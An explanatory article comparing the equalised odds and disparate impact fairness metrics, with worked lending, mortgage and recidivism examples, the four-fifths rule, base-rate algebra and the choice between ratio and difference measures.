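# Equalised odds and disparate impact: why one is often easier to satisfy, and how to choose between them

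## What the two metrics measure and what "easier" can mean

Equalised odds and the disparate impact ratio are group fairness metrics, which measure whether a model's automated decisions treat groups of people, such as women and men, alike. The disparate impact ratio compares how often people in each group get the favourable decision, while equalised odds compares how often the model is wrong about them.

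A model can satisfy one metric and fail the other, and equalised odds is often said to be easier to satisfy. The idea goes back to *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, in which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced equalised odds. They wrote that it becomes easier to achieve as a model becomes more accurate, whereas requiring equal selection rates can rule out even a perfect model.

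### A worked example

Most of the models at issue are binary classifiers, which sort each case into one of two classes. A lender's model, for example, predicts whether an applicant will repay, and the lender approves those it predicts will. Often the model produces a score, and the lender chooses the threshold above which applicants are approved. The table gives invented results for two groups of 200 applicants.

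| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 96 | 62 |
| Would repay, refused | 24 | 18 |
| Would default, approved | 16 | 18 |
| Would default, refused | 64 | 102 |
| All applicants | 200 | 200 |

Each person's label is their recorded outcome, either repayment or default. A group's base rate is the share of its members with a positive label (repayment), which is 60% in group A (120 of 200 people) and 40% in group B (80 of 200). A group's selection rate is the share of its members who get the positive decision, which is 56% in group A (112 of 200) and 40% in group B (80 of 200). Group B's selection rate matches its base rate by coincidence.

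Each error rate is calculated among people with the same label. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of people with a positive label who get the positive decision. In group A, the lender approves 96 of the 120 people who would repay, a TPR of 80%. In group B, it approves 62 of 80, or 77.5%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people with a negative label who get the positive decision. The lender approves 16 of the 80 people in group A who would not repay, an FPR of 20%, and 18 of 120 in group B, or 15%.

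### From rates to fairness metrics

The disparate impact ratio is the lower selection rate divided by the higher, here 40/56, or 0.71. The demographic parity difference is the higher rate minus the lower, here 0.16. Parity would give a ratio of 1 and a difference of 0. *Common fairness metrics*, part of the documentation for the open-source Python library Fairlearn, defines both measures using the highest and lowest selection rates across any number of groups. Other authors choose in advance which group's rate is the numerator. For example, *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) divides a disadvantaged group's rate by a privileged group's, so its ratio can exceed 1.

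Hardt and colleagues define equalised odds as the condition that, among people with the same label, the prediction does not depend on group membership. For a binary classifier, this means that every group has the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. They also propose a looser condition, equal opportunity, which requires only the true positive rates to match. In lending, people who would repay should then have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to, but the chance can differ between groups for people who would default.

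The lender's equal opportunity gap, the difference between the TPRs, is 0.025. The FPRs differ by 0.05. Fairlearn follows the usual convention of taking the larger of the two differences as the equalised odds gap, which is 0.05 here. *Group Fairness Metrics*, a page from an online textbook, also allows the average of the two, which would be about 0.04.

An auditor can calculate the disparate impact ratio and the demographic parity difference from decisions and group memberships alone. Equal opportunity and equalised odds also need labels. To calculate a TPR, the auditor must know how many rejected applicants would have repaid. The table gives that number (24 people in group A, 18 in group B), but a real lender never sees those people repay. Labels can also be wrong, which makes the error rates calculated from them less reliable.

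Equalised odds and demographic parity (equal selection rates) do not imply each other, so equalised odds is not necessarily harder to satisfy just because it requires two equalities instead of one. If the lender's model had a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20% in both groups, it would satisfy equalised odds exactly but approve 56% of group A and 44% of group B, because a larger share of group A would repay. Selection rates can also be equal when error rates are not. As Hardt and colleagues point out, a decision-maker could accept qualified people in one group and the same percentage of people in the other, but choose unqualified ones. Fairlearn therefore mistakenly describes equalised odds as stricter than demographic parity, on the ground that it requires independence from group membership as well as equal error rates.

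### The four-fifths rule

The disparate impact ratio has a well-known cut-off of 0.8. The official source of this cut-off is the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 25 August 1978, although a panel in California had drawn up an 80% test a few years earlier. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US employment discrimination law, adopted the guidelines jointly with the Civil Service Commission, the Department of Labor and the Department of Justice (EEOC, 2016, opening section).

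According to the EEOC's (2024) text of the four-fifths rule, federal enforcement agencies generally regard a selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group as "evidence of adverse impact" if it is below four-fifths of the rate for the most-selected group. They generally do not if it is above four-fifths. The rule covers employment, but if it applied to lending, the lender's ratio of 0.71 would fall below the threshold.

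The same paragraph then allows exceptions in both directions. A smaller difference can still amount to adverse impact if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, or if the employer has discouraged applicants from one group. A larger difference may not amount to adverse impact if the numbers are small and the result is not statistically significant, or if special recruiting has made the pool of minority or female candidates atypical. When numbers are small, a few hires can change the ratio substantially. An employer that hires five of ten men and three of ten women has a ratio of 0.6, and hiring two more women would raise it to 1.

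Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014) brought the rule into machine learning in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*. They defined a data set as having "disparate impact" when the ratio is 0.8 or less, with the majority group in the denominator, and acknowledged that their definition leaves out statistical significance. The guidelines instead put the group with the highest selection rate in the denominator, so the two versions differ whenever that group is a minority.

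The disparate impact ratio is named after a doctrine of US discrimination law that grew out of a Supreme Court case, *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* A court applying that doctrine also weighs factors such as whether the employer had a business need for the practice. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, object that using the metric treats one part of that law as the whole. They add that courts give more weight to significance tests than to the four-fifths rule. A ratio on either side of 0.8 therefore does not settle whether a practice is discriminatory under that law.

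The rule's official standing is in doubt. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the EEOC plans to rescind its interpretive guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026 and effect from January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency has sent the proposed rescission to the White House for review. The disparate impact doctrine would survive because it rests on statute, and software libraries could still use 0.8 as a default.

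### Four meanings of "easier"

Which metric a model comes closer to satisfying can depend on whether disparity is measured as a difference or a ratio. *Group Fairness Metrics* works through a simple hiring model, trained on synthetic data, that selects 22.6% of men, 14.9% of women and 10.8% of non-binary applicants. The demographic parity difference is 0.12. The equalised odds gap is 0.17, mostly because the model misses 36% of the suitable non-binary applicants but only 19% of the suitable men. By these differences, equalised odds is harder to satisfy here. But the disparate impact ratio for the same selection rates is 0.48, far below the 0.8 threshold.

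The equalised odds gap of 0.17 is also sensitive to small changes. The group sizes and error rates imply that only 14 of the 102 non-binary applicants in the test data had a positive label, and that the model missed five of them. If it had missed four, the equalised odds gap would have been 0.10 and the demographic parity difference 0.11, so the equalised odds gap would have been the smaller of the two instead of the larger.

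When people call equalised odds easier to satisfy, they may mean that its gap is smaller before anyone tries to reduce it. A team that trains a model for accuracy alone may find that error rates are closer together across groups than selection rates. The lender's model is an example, with an equalised odds gap of 0.05 and a demographic parity difference of 0.16. As Hardt and colleagues remark about accurate models, differences in error rates disappear as errors do, while selection rates stay as far apart as the base rates.

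Or they may mean easier to improve through mitigation, which is any change to the data, training or decision thresholds that a team makes to reduce a fairness gap. The easier metric is then the one whose gap shrinks more, even if that gap started larger. Suppose a repair to the lender's model cut the demographic parity difference from 0.16 to 0.04 and the equalised odds gap from 0.05 to 0.04. The repair would have removed three quarters of the first gap but only a fifth of the second, a difference that the final figures alone would not show.

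A metric can also be easier in the sense that satisfying it sacrifices less accuracy or profit. Reducing a gap usually means overruling some decisions that the model got right. Hardt and colleagues describe a crude repair that uses only the model's yes or no and the applicant's group, and reverses some decisions at random. To lift group B to four-fifths of group A's selection rate this way, the lender must approve ten more of the 120 people it refused in group B. Since 102 of those 120 would default, the ten new loans include eight or nine bad ones on average, and the lender makes about seven fewer correct decisions out of 400. Full parity in selection rates would mean about 22 fewer correct decisions. Equalising both error rates exactly with the same method would mean at least about six fewer. On these invented figures, equalised odds sacrifices far fewer correct decisions than parity, but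 only slightly fewer than the four-fifths rule.

The remaining meaning of "easier" is that models pass the customary cut-off for one metric more often than the cut-off for the other. The cut-off for the disparate impact ratio is 0.8, from the four-fifths rule. That rule covers only selection rates, so anyone who declares that a model "passes" equalised odds has taken a tolerance from somewhere else. The lender's model passes comfortably with a tolerance of 0.1 but fails with 0.03. A high pass rate may therefore reflect only a lenient cut-off.

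The four senses of "easier" need different kinds of evidence. Once the base rates are known, algebra explains much of the starting gap. How far mitigation closes a gap, and what is lost in doing so, have to be found by experiment, and the results can vary with the data set and the method. Pass rates depend on chosen conventions. Equalised odds could be easier in one sense but not in another, so the claim needs a separate test for each.

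The claim that one metric is easier to satisfy also applies only to models that predict something, because a lender can satisfy both metrics without predicting anything. A lender that approves everyone has a TPR and an FPR of 100% in both groups and a disparate impact ratio of exactly 1. One that refuses everyone also has equal rates across groups, although its disparate impact ratio is undefined because it is zero divided by zero. A lender that tosses a coin for each applicant will, on average, approve half of each group and half of the people with each label within each group. Hardt and colleagues note how easily equalised odds can be satisfied this way, and the same is true of equal selection. A model that has learned very little makes decisions that are close to random, so a small gap on either metric is worth reading alongside the model's accuracy.

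## What the mathematics shows about base rates

One equation connects the two metrics. If p is a group's base rate, then:

selection rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

The first term is the share of the group who have a positive label and get the positive decision. The second is the share who have a negative label and get the positive decision. In the lender's group A, 60% of applicants would repay and the lender approves 80% of them, so the first term is 48 percentage points. The other 40% would default and the lender approves 20% of them, which adds 8 points and brings the selection rate to 56%. For group B, the terms are 31 and 9 points, so the selection rate is 40%.

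The base rate is the only term in the equation that the lender cannot change by choosing a different model. If base rates differ between groups, equal error rates will therefore usually produce unequal selection rates.

### Perfect prediction

A perfect classifier, which matches every label (even a wrong one), has a TPR of 100% and an FPR of 0% in every group, so its equalised odds gap is zero. The equation then reduces to selection rate = p, and the disparate impact ratio equals the ratio of the base rates. If the lender could predict repayment perfectly, it would approve 60% of group A and 40% of group B, giving a ratio of 0.67, lower than the 0.71 of its imperfect model.

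Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025), in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, calculated this ratio for two data sets that fairness researchers often use. The Adult data set records whether people in a US census earned more than $50,000 a year. In the paper's training data, 30.9% of men and 11.2% of women did, so perfect prediction gives a ratio of 0.36. The Law School data set records whether law students passed the bar exam. The pass rates are 92.3% in the larger racial group and 72.3% in the smaller, for a ratio of 0.78. A model that made no mistakes would therefore fall below the four-fifths threshold on both data sets.

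Trained models behave similarly. Khatti and colleagues trained neural networks under a constraint that required the ratio to stay at or above a chosen floor, and repeated the training with different floors. The constraint made no difference until the floor reached 0.3 to 0.4 on Adult and 0.7 to 0.8 on Law School, so the unconstrained models already had ratios near those of a perfect predictor.

For a perfect predictor, the same paper lists an "equal opportunity violation" of 0.70 on Adult and 0.74 on Law School. Neither figure is an equal opportunity gap in the usual sense, because a perfect predictor's gap is zero by that definition. The Adult figure is the difference between men's share of all high earners (85%) and women's (15%), which depends partly on how many men and women the data set contains.

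### Equal error rates, unequal selection rates

Real models make mistakes, so it matters what happens when error rates are equal but not zero. McNamara (2019), in *Equalized Odds Implies Partially Equalized Outcomes Under Realistic Assumptions*, proved exactly how far apart the selection rates must then be. The proof starts by rearranging the equation:

selection rate = FPR + p × (TPR − FPR)

Under equalised odds, both groups have the same TPR and the same FPR. Subtracting one group's selection rate from the other's cancels the first term and leaves:

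selection-rate gap = (TPR − FPR) × base-rate gap

TPR minus FPR measures how well the model separates the two labels. It is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for a coin toss. For a model that beats chance but makes mistakes, it is between 0 and 1, so the selection-rate gap is smaller than the base-rate gap but greater than zero. In the earlier example of a lender with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20% in both groups, the selection-rate gap is 0.6 times the 20-point base-rate gap, or 12 points.

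Equalised odds thus partly narrows the difference between groups, which McNamara calls "partially equalized outcomes". The narrowing comes entirely from the model's mistakes. Group B contains more people who would default, so it receives more of the mistaken approvals, and group A contains more people who would repay, so it receives more of the mistaken refusals. As the model improves, it makes fewer mistakes of both kinds, and the selection rates move apart towards the base rates.

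A second theorem of McNamara's covers error rates that are only roughly equal. The selection-rate gap then lies within a range centred on the value above, and the range widens in proportion to the difference allowed between the groups' error rates. For example, with base rates of 60% and 40%, a lender could have a TPR of 67.5% and an FPR of 22.5% in group A, and 82.5% and 27.5% in group B. It would then approve 49.5% of each group, but only because applicants in group B who would repay are 15 points more likely to get a loan than those in group A.

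Exact statistical parity and exact equalised odds are almost never possible together. Under equalised odds, the gap in selection rates between two groups equals the gap in their base rates multiplied by the true positive rate minus the false positive rate (TPR − FPR). *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) sets the selection-rate gap to zero, which requires either equal base rates or a TPR equal to the FPR. A model whose TPR equals its FPR predicts no better than chance. *Fairness Metrics* (Garg, Villasenor and Foggo, 2020) had derived the same result in the same way.

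Bargh and colleagues also present the conflict as a graph, with the FPR on the horizontal axis and the TPR on the vertical. If a bank must select 30% of a group, the possible combinations of FPR and TPR form a straight line whose slope depends on the group's base rate. The lines for two groups with different base rates cross only once, where both rates are 30%, which is what random selection would produce.

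### The mortgage example

Bargh and colleagues illustrate their result with an invented bank that preselects mortgage applications for closer examination. Of the 6,000 applicants who are well established in work, 2,000 would repay on time (a base rate of 1/3), as would 200 of the 2,000 young workers (1/10). The first two rows of the table use error rates from the paper, and the other two extend the example to more accurate models. Both groups have the same error rates in every row.

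| TPR | FPR | Established workers selected | Young workers selected | Difference | Disparate impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 30.0% | 30.0% | 0 points | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 43.3% | 34.0% | 9.3 points | 0.78 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 36.7% | 18.0% | 18.7 points | 0.49 |
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 33.3% | 10.0% | 23.3 points | 0.30 |

All four models satisfy equalised odds exactly, but their disparate impact ratios range from 1 to 0.30. Only the useless model in the first row passes the four-fifths rule. Each improvement in prediction lowers the ratio, mainly because the bank preselects fewer young workers who would not repay. It preselects 680 young workers in the second row, 540 of whom would not repay, and 200 in the last row, all of whom would repay.

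The bank can have parity with a useful model if it accepts unequal error rates, and Bargh and colleagues give two ways to do this. The bank could keep a TPR of 70% in both groups and select 30% of each, which would make the FPR 10% for established workers and 26% for young workers. Or it could keep an FPR of 30% in both groups and select 35% of each, which would make the TPR 45% for established workers and 80% for young workers. The second option would turn away 1,100 of the 2,000 established workers who would repay.

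### When a model with equal error rates passes the four-fifths rule

The four-fifths rule asks for less than parity, so a useful model can satisfy both the rule and equalised odds. The condition below is an original calculation and does not come from any of these papers. Let pH be the higher base rate and pL the lower. The rule requires the lower selection rate to be at least 0.8 times the higher:

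pL × TPR + (1 − pL) × FPR ≥ 0.8 × [pH × TPR + (1 − pH) × FPR]

Dividing both sides by the TPR and collecting the terms that contain FPR/TPR gives:

FPR/TPR ≥ (0.8·pH − pL) / (0.2 + 0.8·pH − pL)

If pL is at least 0.8 times pH, the right-hand side is zero or negative and every model with equal error rates passes, including a perfect one. Otherwise, the model has to make enough false positives, relative to its true positives, to raise the less-selected group's selection rate to at least 0.8 times the other group's. The table applies the condition to the four pairs of base rates introduced so far.

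| Example | Base rates | Ratio under perfect prediction | Lowest FPR/TPR that passes | FPR needed if TPR is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage bank | 33.3% and 10% | 0.30 | 0.45 | 36% |
| Adult | 30.9% and 11.2% | 0.36 | 0.40 | 32% |
| Lender | 60% and 40% | 0.67 | 0.29 | 23% |
| Law School | 92.3% and 72.3% | 0.78 | 0.07 | 6% |

On the Law School dataset, a model can satisfy both equalised odds and the four-fifths rule with a modest number of errors. On Adult, a model that finds 80% of high earners would also have to misclassify about a third of everyone else to satisfy both. Only a poor model can do so on data like Adult.

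A bank can also meet the condition by becoming less accurate. With a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 30%, the mortgage bank has an FPR/TPR of 0.43 and narrowly fails. Raising the FPR to 32% in both groups would lift the disparate impact ratio just above 0.8. The bank would do this by preselecting 116 more applicants, none of whom would repay.

### Splitting the selection-rate gap into three parts

Most models have unequal error rates as well as unequal base rates, and it is useful to know how much each contributes to the selection-rate gap. The selection rate is a sum of two products, p × TPR and (1 − p) × FPR. The difference between two products equals the average of the first factor times the difference in the second, plus the average of the second factor times the difference in the first. Applying this rule to both products and adding the results gives:

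selection-rate gap = mean p × TPR gap + mean (1 − p) × FPR gap + base-rate gap × (mean TPR − mean FPR)

The means are simple averages over the two groups, each gap is the first group's rate minus the second's, and the split is exact. Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, prove a version that weights the error-rate gaps by one group's base rate. With averages, the size of each part does not depend on which group comes first.

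When error rates are equal, the first two parts are zero and the third, the base-rate term, is McNamara's formula. The table divides the gap into these parts for three cases, in percentage points.

| Case | From the TPR gap | From the FPR gap | From base rates | Selection-rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender | 1.25 | 2.5 | 12.25 | 16 |
| Mortgage bank selecting 30% of each group | 0 | −12.2 | 12.2 | 0 |
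| McNamara's reoffending model | 6.6 | 6.1 | 1.8 | 14.5 |

More than three quarters of the lender's gap comes from the difference in base rates, so equalising its error rates would remove less than a quarter of the gap. The mortgage bank selects both groups at the same rate only because its higher false positive rate for young workers exactly offsets their lower base rate.

The third case is a model that McNamara trained on 7,214 records from Broward County, Florida, to predict whether people would reoffend within two years, so the "positive" prediction is the unfavourable one. In the test data, 54.1% of African Americans and 39.9% of everyone else reoffended, and the model's average predictions were close, at 55.2% and 40.7%. But it was a weak predictor. Among people who did not reoffend, the average predicted risk was 47.8% for African Americans and 36.2% for others. Among those who did,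 it was 61.5% and 47.4%. The equalised odds gap of 14.1 points is almost as large as the selection-rate gap of 14.5 points, and the base-rate term accounts for only 1.8 points of the selection-rate gap. Because the model separates reoffenders from others so poorly, nearly all the difference between groups appears as a difference in error rates.

A stronger model on Adult falls between the lender and the reoffending model. Rivas and Frank trained a logistic regression for accuracy alone, without sex as an input. Averaged over three runs, its selection rate was 19 percentage points higher for men than for women, and its TPR was 12 points higher, although the TPR gap varied considerably between runs. The model's overall accuracy figures imply a base-rate term of roughly 10 points, about half the selection-rate gap, and an FPR gap of about 8 points. The equalised odds gap is therefore about 12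 points, which is smaller than the selection-rate gap but far from zero.

The split also shows when the selection-rate gap must be larger than the equalised odds gap. The weights on the two error-rate gaps add up to 1, so their weighted sum can't exceed the equalised odds gap. If the base-rate term is more than twice the equalised odds gap, the selection-rate gap must therefore be the larger of the two, even if the error-rate gaps offset part of the base-rate term. The lender meets this condition, with a base-rate term of 12.25 points and an equalised odds gap of 5. In a model that achieves parity, the error-rate gaps must cancel the base-rate term, so the equalised odds gap must be at least as large as that term. The mortgage bank's equalised odds gap is 15.6 points, and its base-rate term is 12.2.

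When base rates are equal, the base-rate term disappears and equalised odds becomes the stricter condition, because equal error rates then guarantee equal selection rates but not the reverse. In an extreme case from Rivas and Frank, half of each group has a positive label, and a model is right about everyone in one group and wrong about everyone in the other. Its disparate impact ratio is a perfect 1, but its equalised odds gap is 100 percentage points, the largest possible.

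### Why one threshold also opens an error-rate gap

McNamara's formula describes models that already satisfy equalised odds. If base rates differ between groups, a model trained for accuracy and used with one threshold for everyone will usually have unequal error rates. This is true even if its scores are calibrated within each group, meaning that each score equals the observed frequency of the positive outcome among the group's members who receive it.

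*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) demonstrates the effect with a simulation of 20,000 people in two equal groups. The base rates are 50% in group A and 30% in group B. Each person has a signal that is equally informative about their label in both groups. The score is the probability of a positive label given the signal and the group's base rate, which makes it calibrated by construction. With a threshold of 0.50 for everyone, the false positive rate is 26.7% in group A and 9.3% in group B. The model misses 28.2% of people with positive labels in group A and 52.6% in group B, and no other threshold shared by both groups closes the gap.

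This happens because group B has a lower base rate, so its members need a stronger signal than members of group A to reach a score of 0.50. A smaller share of group B therefore passes the threshold, both among people with positive labels and among those with negative ones. These figures imply selection rates of 49% for group A and 21% for group B, which give a disparate impact ratio of 0.42. The model fails on both metrics, with an equalised odds gap of 24 percentage points and a selection-rate gap of 29.

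Using a separate threshold for each group can correct the gap in error rates, at some loss of accuracy. When Darapaneni and colleagues lower group B's threshold to 0.30, its FPR rises to 26.9% and its TPR to 73.4%, both within two points of group A's. Group B's selection rate also rises to 41%, which brings the disparate impact ratio to 0.83. The model therefore passes the four-fifths rule, although the change was aimed only at equalised odds. By the condition derived above, a model with equal error rates and these base rates passes if its FPR/TPR is at least 0.33, and this model's is about 0.37. A model accurate enough to bring FPR/TPR below 0.33 would fail the rule even with equal error rates.

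Camp (2025) proved in *Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios* that the pattern in the simulation holds generally under two main assumptions. First, the same score must correspond to the same outcome rate in both groups, and higher scores to higher rates. Second, the group with the higher base rate must become steadily more over-represented as scores rise. That group then has a higher selection rate, TPR and FPR at any threshold that selects some people but not others. Camp cites earlier research that found that the second assumption held in data on reoffending, loan approvals, police searches and law school admissions.

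Camp checks the result against COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. The scores approximately satisfy both assumptions for Black and white defendants in Broward County. The recorded reoffending rate is higher among Black defendants, and the errors follow the predicted pattern. As Darapaneni and colleagues recount, the news organisation ProPublica found in 2016 that the tool had labelled 44.9% of Black defendants who did not reoffend as high risk, compared with 23.5% of white ones. Among defendants who did reoffend, it had labelled 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of white ones as low risk. The developer replied that similar proportions of each group's high-risk defendants had reoffended, which is compatible with ProPublica's findings when base rates differ.

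An error-rate gap can change while the tool stays the same. Camp describes a hypothetical county whose police start arresting many more Black residents for minor offences. Most of the new defendants are low-risk, and the tool correctly gives them low scores. They add to the number of Black defendants who do not reoffend, which lowers the false positive rate for Black defendants. The equalised odds gap shrinks even though the police have become less fair.

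The pattern has exceptions where Camp's second assumption fails. In an example from Garg and colleagues, 100 people in an orange group (base rate 56%) and 100 in a blue group (base rate 51%) each receive one of three calibrated scores. More people have the middle score in the blue group, and more have the top score in the orange group. A threshold just below the middle score selects 60 people from each group. The disparate impact ratio is 1, so the model satisfies parity, but it misses equalised odds because the FPR is 45% in the orange group and 51% in the blue. Raising the threshold above the middle score would select 40 people from the orange group and 20 from the blue, halving the ratio.

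Accuracy determines how much of the difference between groups shows up in error rates. The next table extends the simulation to weaker and stronger signals, keeping the base rates at 50% and 30% and the single threshold at 0.50. The calculations are original and assume that signals follow bell curves with equal spread. The second row roughly matches the simulation.

| Accuracy | Equalised odds gap | Selection-rate gap | Base-rate term | Disparate impact ratio |
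|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 48 points | 43 points | 3 points | 0.14 |
| 75% | 27 points | 30 points | 8 points | 0.41 |
| 85% | 12 points | 23 points | 13 points | 0.54 |
| 94% | 4 points | 21 points | 17 points | 0.59 |
| 98% | 1 point | 20 points | 19 points | 0.60 |
| 100% | 0 points | 20 points | 20 points | 0.60 |

As accuracy rises, the equalised odds gap falls to zero, while the selection-rate gap never falls below the 20-point difference in base rates. The base-rate term grows from a small part of the selection-rate gap to all of it. Accurate models therefore start out closer to satisfying equalised odds than equal selection rates. The weakest model in the table, however, has a larger equalised odds gap than selection-rate gap. The two gaps are equal at an accuracy of about 72%.

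The disparate impact ratio rises with accuracy in this table, whereas it fell in the mortgage example. The mortgage models had equal error rates, so their mistakes made the selection rates more similar. With a single threshold and a weak signal, hardly anyone in group B reaches the threshold, and the mistakes widen the gap between the selection rates. In both cases, a perfectly accurate model's ratio equals the ratio of the base rates, but an imperfect model's ratio can be above or below it.

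The equalised odds gap shrinks as errors become rarer because it is a difference between rates, but the disparity can persist when measured as a ratio. Under Camp's assumptions, either the rate at which the model misses positive cases differs between groups by a factor of at least the ratio of the base rates, or the FPR differs by a factor of at least the ratio of the shares with negative labels, or both. In the 98% row, the FPR is 2.3% in group A and 1.3% in group B, a difference of one percentage point, but a person in group A with a negative label is still about 1.7 times as likely to get a mistaken positive decision.

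Better training and better information can both make a model more accurate, but only better information reliably closes the equalised odds gap. In *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018) studied scores before anyone applies a threshold. They measured the difference in average scores between groups, which corresponds to the selection-rate gap, and the same difference among people with the same label, which corresponds to the equalised odds gap. They proved that when a model comes close to the best possible score, the first difference is at least as large as the variation in base rates. The second is at least as large as that variation multiplied by the noise in the task, which is the uncertainty about outcomes that remains even after the best use of the available data.

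Every row of the table uses the best possible score for its signal, so more training cannot move a model from one row to the next. Liu and colleagues found that as a model approaches the best score its data allow, the guaranteed violation of both criteria grows. A lender that has learned all it can from its application forms would need more informative data about applicants to bring the groups' error rates closer together. With perfectly informative data, its equalised odds gap would disappear, but its approval rates would still differ by the full gap in base rates.

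## How ratios, differences and cut-offs decide which test is passed

Part of the contrast between the two metrics comes from how people measure them. Auditors usually require a disparate impact ratio of at least 0.8. They usually express equalised odds as a difference, and a common tolerance for differences is 0.1. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) applies 0.1 to the demographic parity difference and treats both 0.8 and 0.1 as research conventions with no legal force in any of the fields studied. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026), a hiring audit, extends the 0.8 cut-off "by analogy" to two measures of ranking quality.

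A ratio of 0.8 and a difference of 0.1 make different demands. Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics*, proved that for any two rates:

1 − ratio = difference / larger rate

The larger rate can't exceed 1, so 1 − ratio is never smaller than the difference. A ratio test is therefore at least as strict as a difference test at the same tolerance. Selection rates of 2% and 1% differ by 0.01, but their ratio is 0.5. Rates of 90% and 80% differ by 0.10, and their ratio is 0.89.

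The customary cut-offs allow different amounts of disparity, so either test can be stricter. By Yeh and colleagues' equation, the four-fifths rule allows selection rates to differ by up to 0.2 times the larger rate, which is 0.1 when the larger rate is 0.5.

| Higher selection rate | Lowest other rate that passes a ratio of 0.8 | Lowest other rate that passes a difference of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.6% | 0% |
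| 20% | 16% | 10% |
| 50% | 40% | 40% |
| 90% | 72% | 80% |

An employer that hires 2% of men and no women passes the difference test. The ratio test can also give odd results. In *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, Raghavan and Kim compare an employer that hires 2% of white and 1.5% of Black applicants with one that hires 90% and 73%. The first fails the four-fifths rule with a gap of half a percentage point, while the second passes with a gap of 17 points. Raghavan and Kim doubt that the first employer is the greater threat to equal opportunity, since its gap affects far fewer Black applicants.

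Researchers sometimes confuse ratios with differences. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) describes the four-fifths rule as a maximum difference of 0.2, which is correct only if the more-selected group's rate is 100%. Selection rates of 30% and 15% differ by 0.15, so they would pass this version, but their ratio is 0.5, well below the 0.8 that the rule requires.

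### Both metrics on the same scale

Equalised odds can also be measured as a ratio. Fairlearn calculates the ratio of the groups' TPRs and the ratio of their FPRs, and reports the smaller. The table compares this ratio with the other measures for the lender's model and for the 98% accurate model in the bell-curve calculations above.

| Model | Demographic parity difference | Equalised odds gap | Disparate impact ratio | Equalised odds ratio |
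|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| 98% accurate model | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

The two models pass equalised odds and fail parity when both metrics are measured as differences with a tolerance of 0.1. They fail both tests by similar margins when the metrics are measured as ratios with a cut-off of 0.8, so equalised odds looks much easier only when its gap is measured as a difference.

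Greater accuracy would not make the second model pass on the ratio scale, because the ratio of its FPRs levels off at about 0.65 as errors become rarer. The only exception is a model with no false positives, because both rates are then zero and Yeh and colleagues count that case as fair.

### The case for ratios

Yeh and colleagues used two data sets to test how often the two scales disagree. They compared Black and white defendants in COMPAS, and Democratic and Republican speakers in LIAR, a collection of statements labelled as lies or not. For each setting, they drew the parameters of 1.5 million logistic regression models at random and compared the groups' FPRs, false negative rates and accuracy. Most random models predict badly, so the experiment shows which combinations of difference and ratio are possible but gives little evidence of which are common.

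Differences and ratios nearly agreed for accuracy, because the models' accuracy stayed between about 0.3 and 0.7, and a difference of 0.1 there corresponds to a ratio between 0.75 and 0.86. The error rates ranged from 0 to 1, where the same difference can correspond to any ratio from 0 to 0.9. When the researchers removed group membership and its proxies from the inputs, the differences in error rates became much smaller, but the ratios still varied across almost the whole range. So a model can meet a limit on the difference without anyone trying to make it fair.

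They then trained models to be accurate and fair. In one set of runs, they added a penalty for either the difference or the shortfall in the ratio, with 100 penalty weights and 100 random starts for each. Both penalties led to nearly the same combinations of difference and ratio. In the other set, they used a Seldonian algorithm, a training method designed to guarantee with high confidence that a model stays within a stated limit, and the choice of measure mattered. For equal opportunity on COMPAS, models trained under a limit on the difference had widely varying ratios, whereas under a limit on the ratio, the two measures moved together.

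Yeh and colleagues recommend ratios unless the application gives a reason to prefer differences. Several researchers told them they had used differences only because earlier papers did. They also advise anyone who trains a model on a difference to report the ratio as well. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) makes a similar case for ratios, arguing that differences understate disparities when the outcome is rare.

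Ratios can be unstable at the low rates where they are most useful. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), a benchmark of face verification, warns that this happens as the lowest group's error rate nears zero. If a model makes one false positive among 1,000 people in one group and two among 1,000 in the other, the ratio is 0.5, and one more error would change it to 1 or 0.33. Ratios also don't show how many people a gap affects, which was Raghavan and Kim's objection. Publishing each group's rates alongside the ratio or difference would let readers check both the relative and the absolute gap.

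### Which outcome the ratio counts

A ratio also changes when an auditor counts refusals instead of approvals. Approval rates of 90% and 80% have a ratio of 0.89 and pass the four-fifths rule. The same decisions produce refusal rates of 10% and 20%, with a ratio of 0.5. The difference between the groups' rates is 0.10 either way. The refusal ratio is lower than the approval ratio whenever the groups' approval rates add up to more than 100%.

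The EEOC's rule refers to selection rates, so in hiring the positive outcome is being selected. Elsewhere, the person who codes the data decides which outcome counts as positive. In Narla's two lending data sets, the models predict default, so a "positive" prediction harms the applicant, and a disadvantaged group has a ratio above 1.

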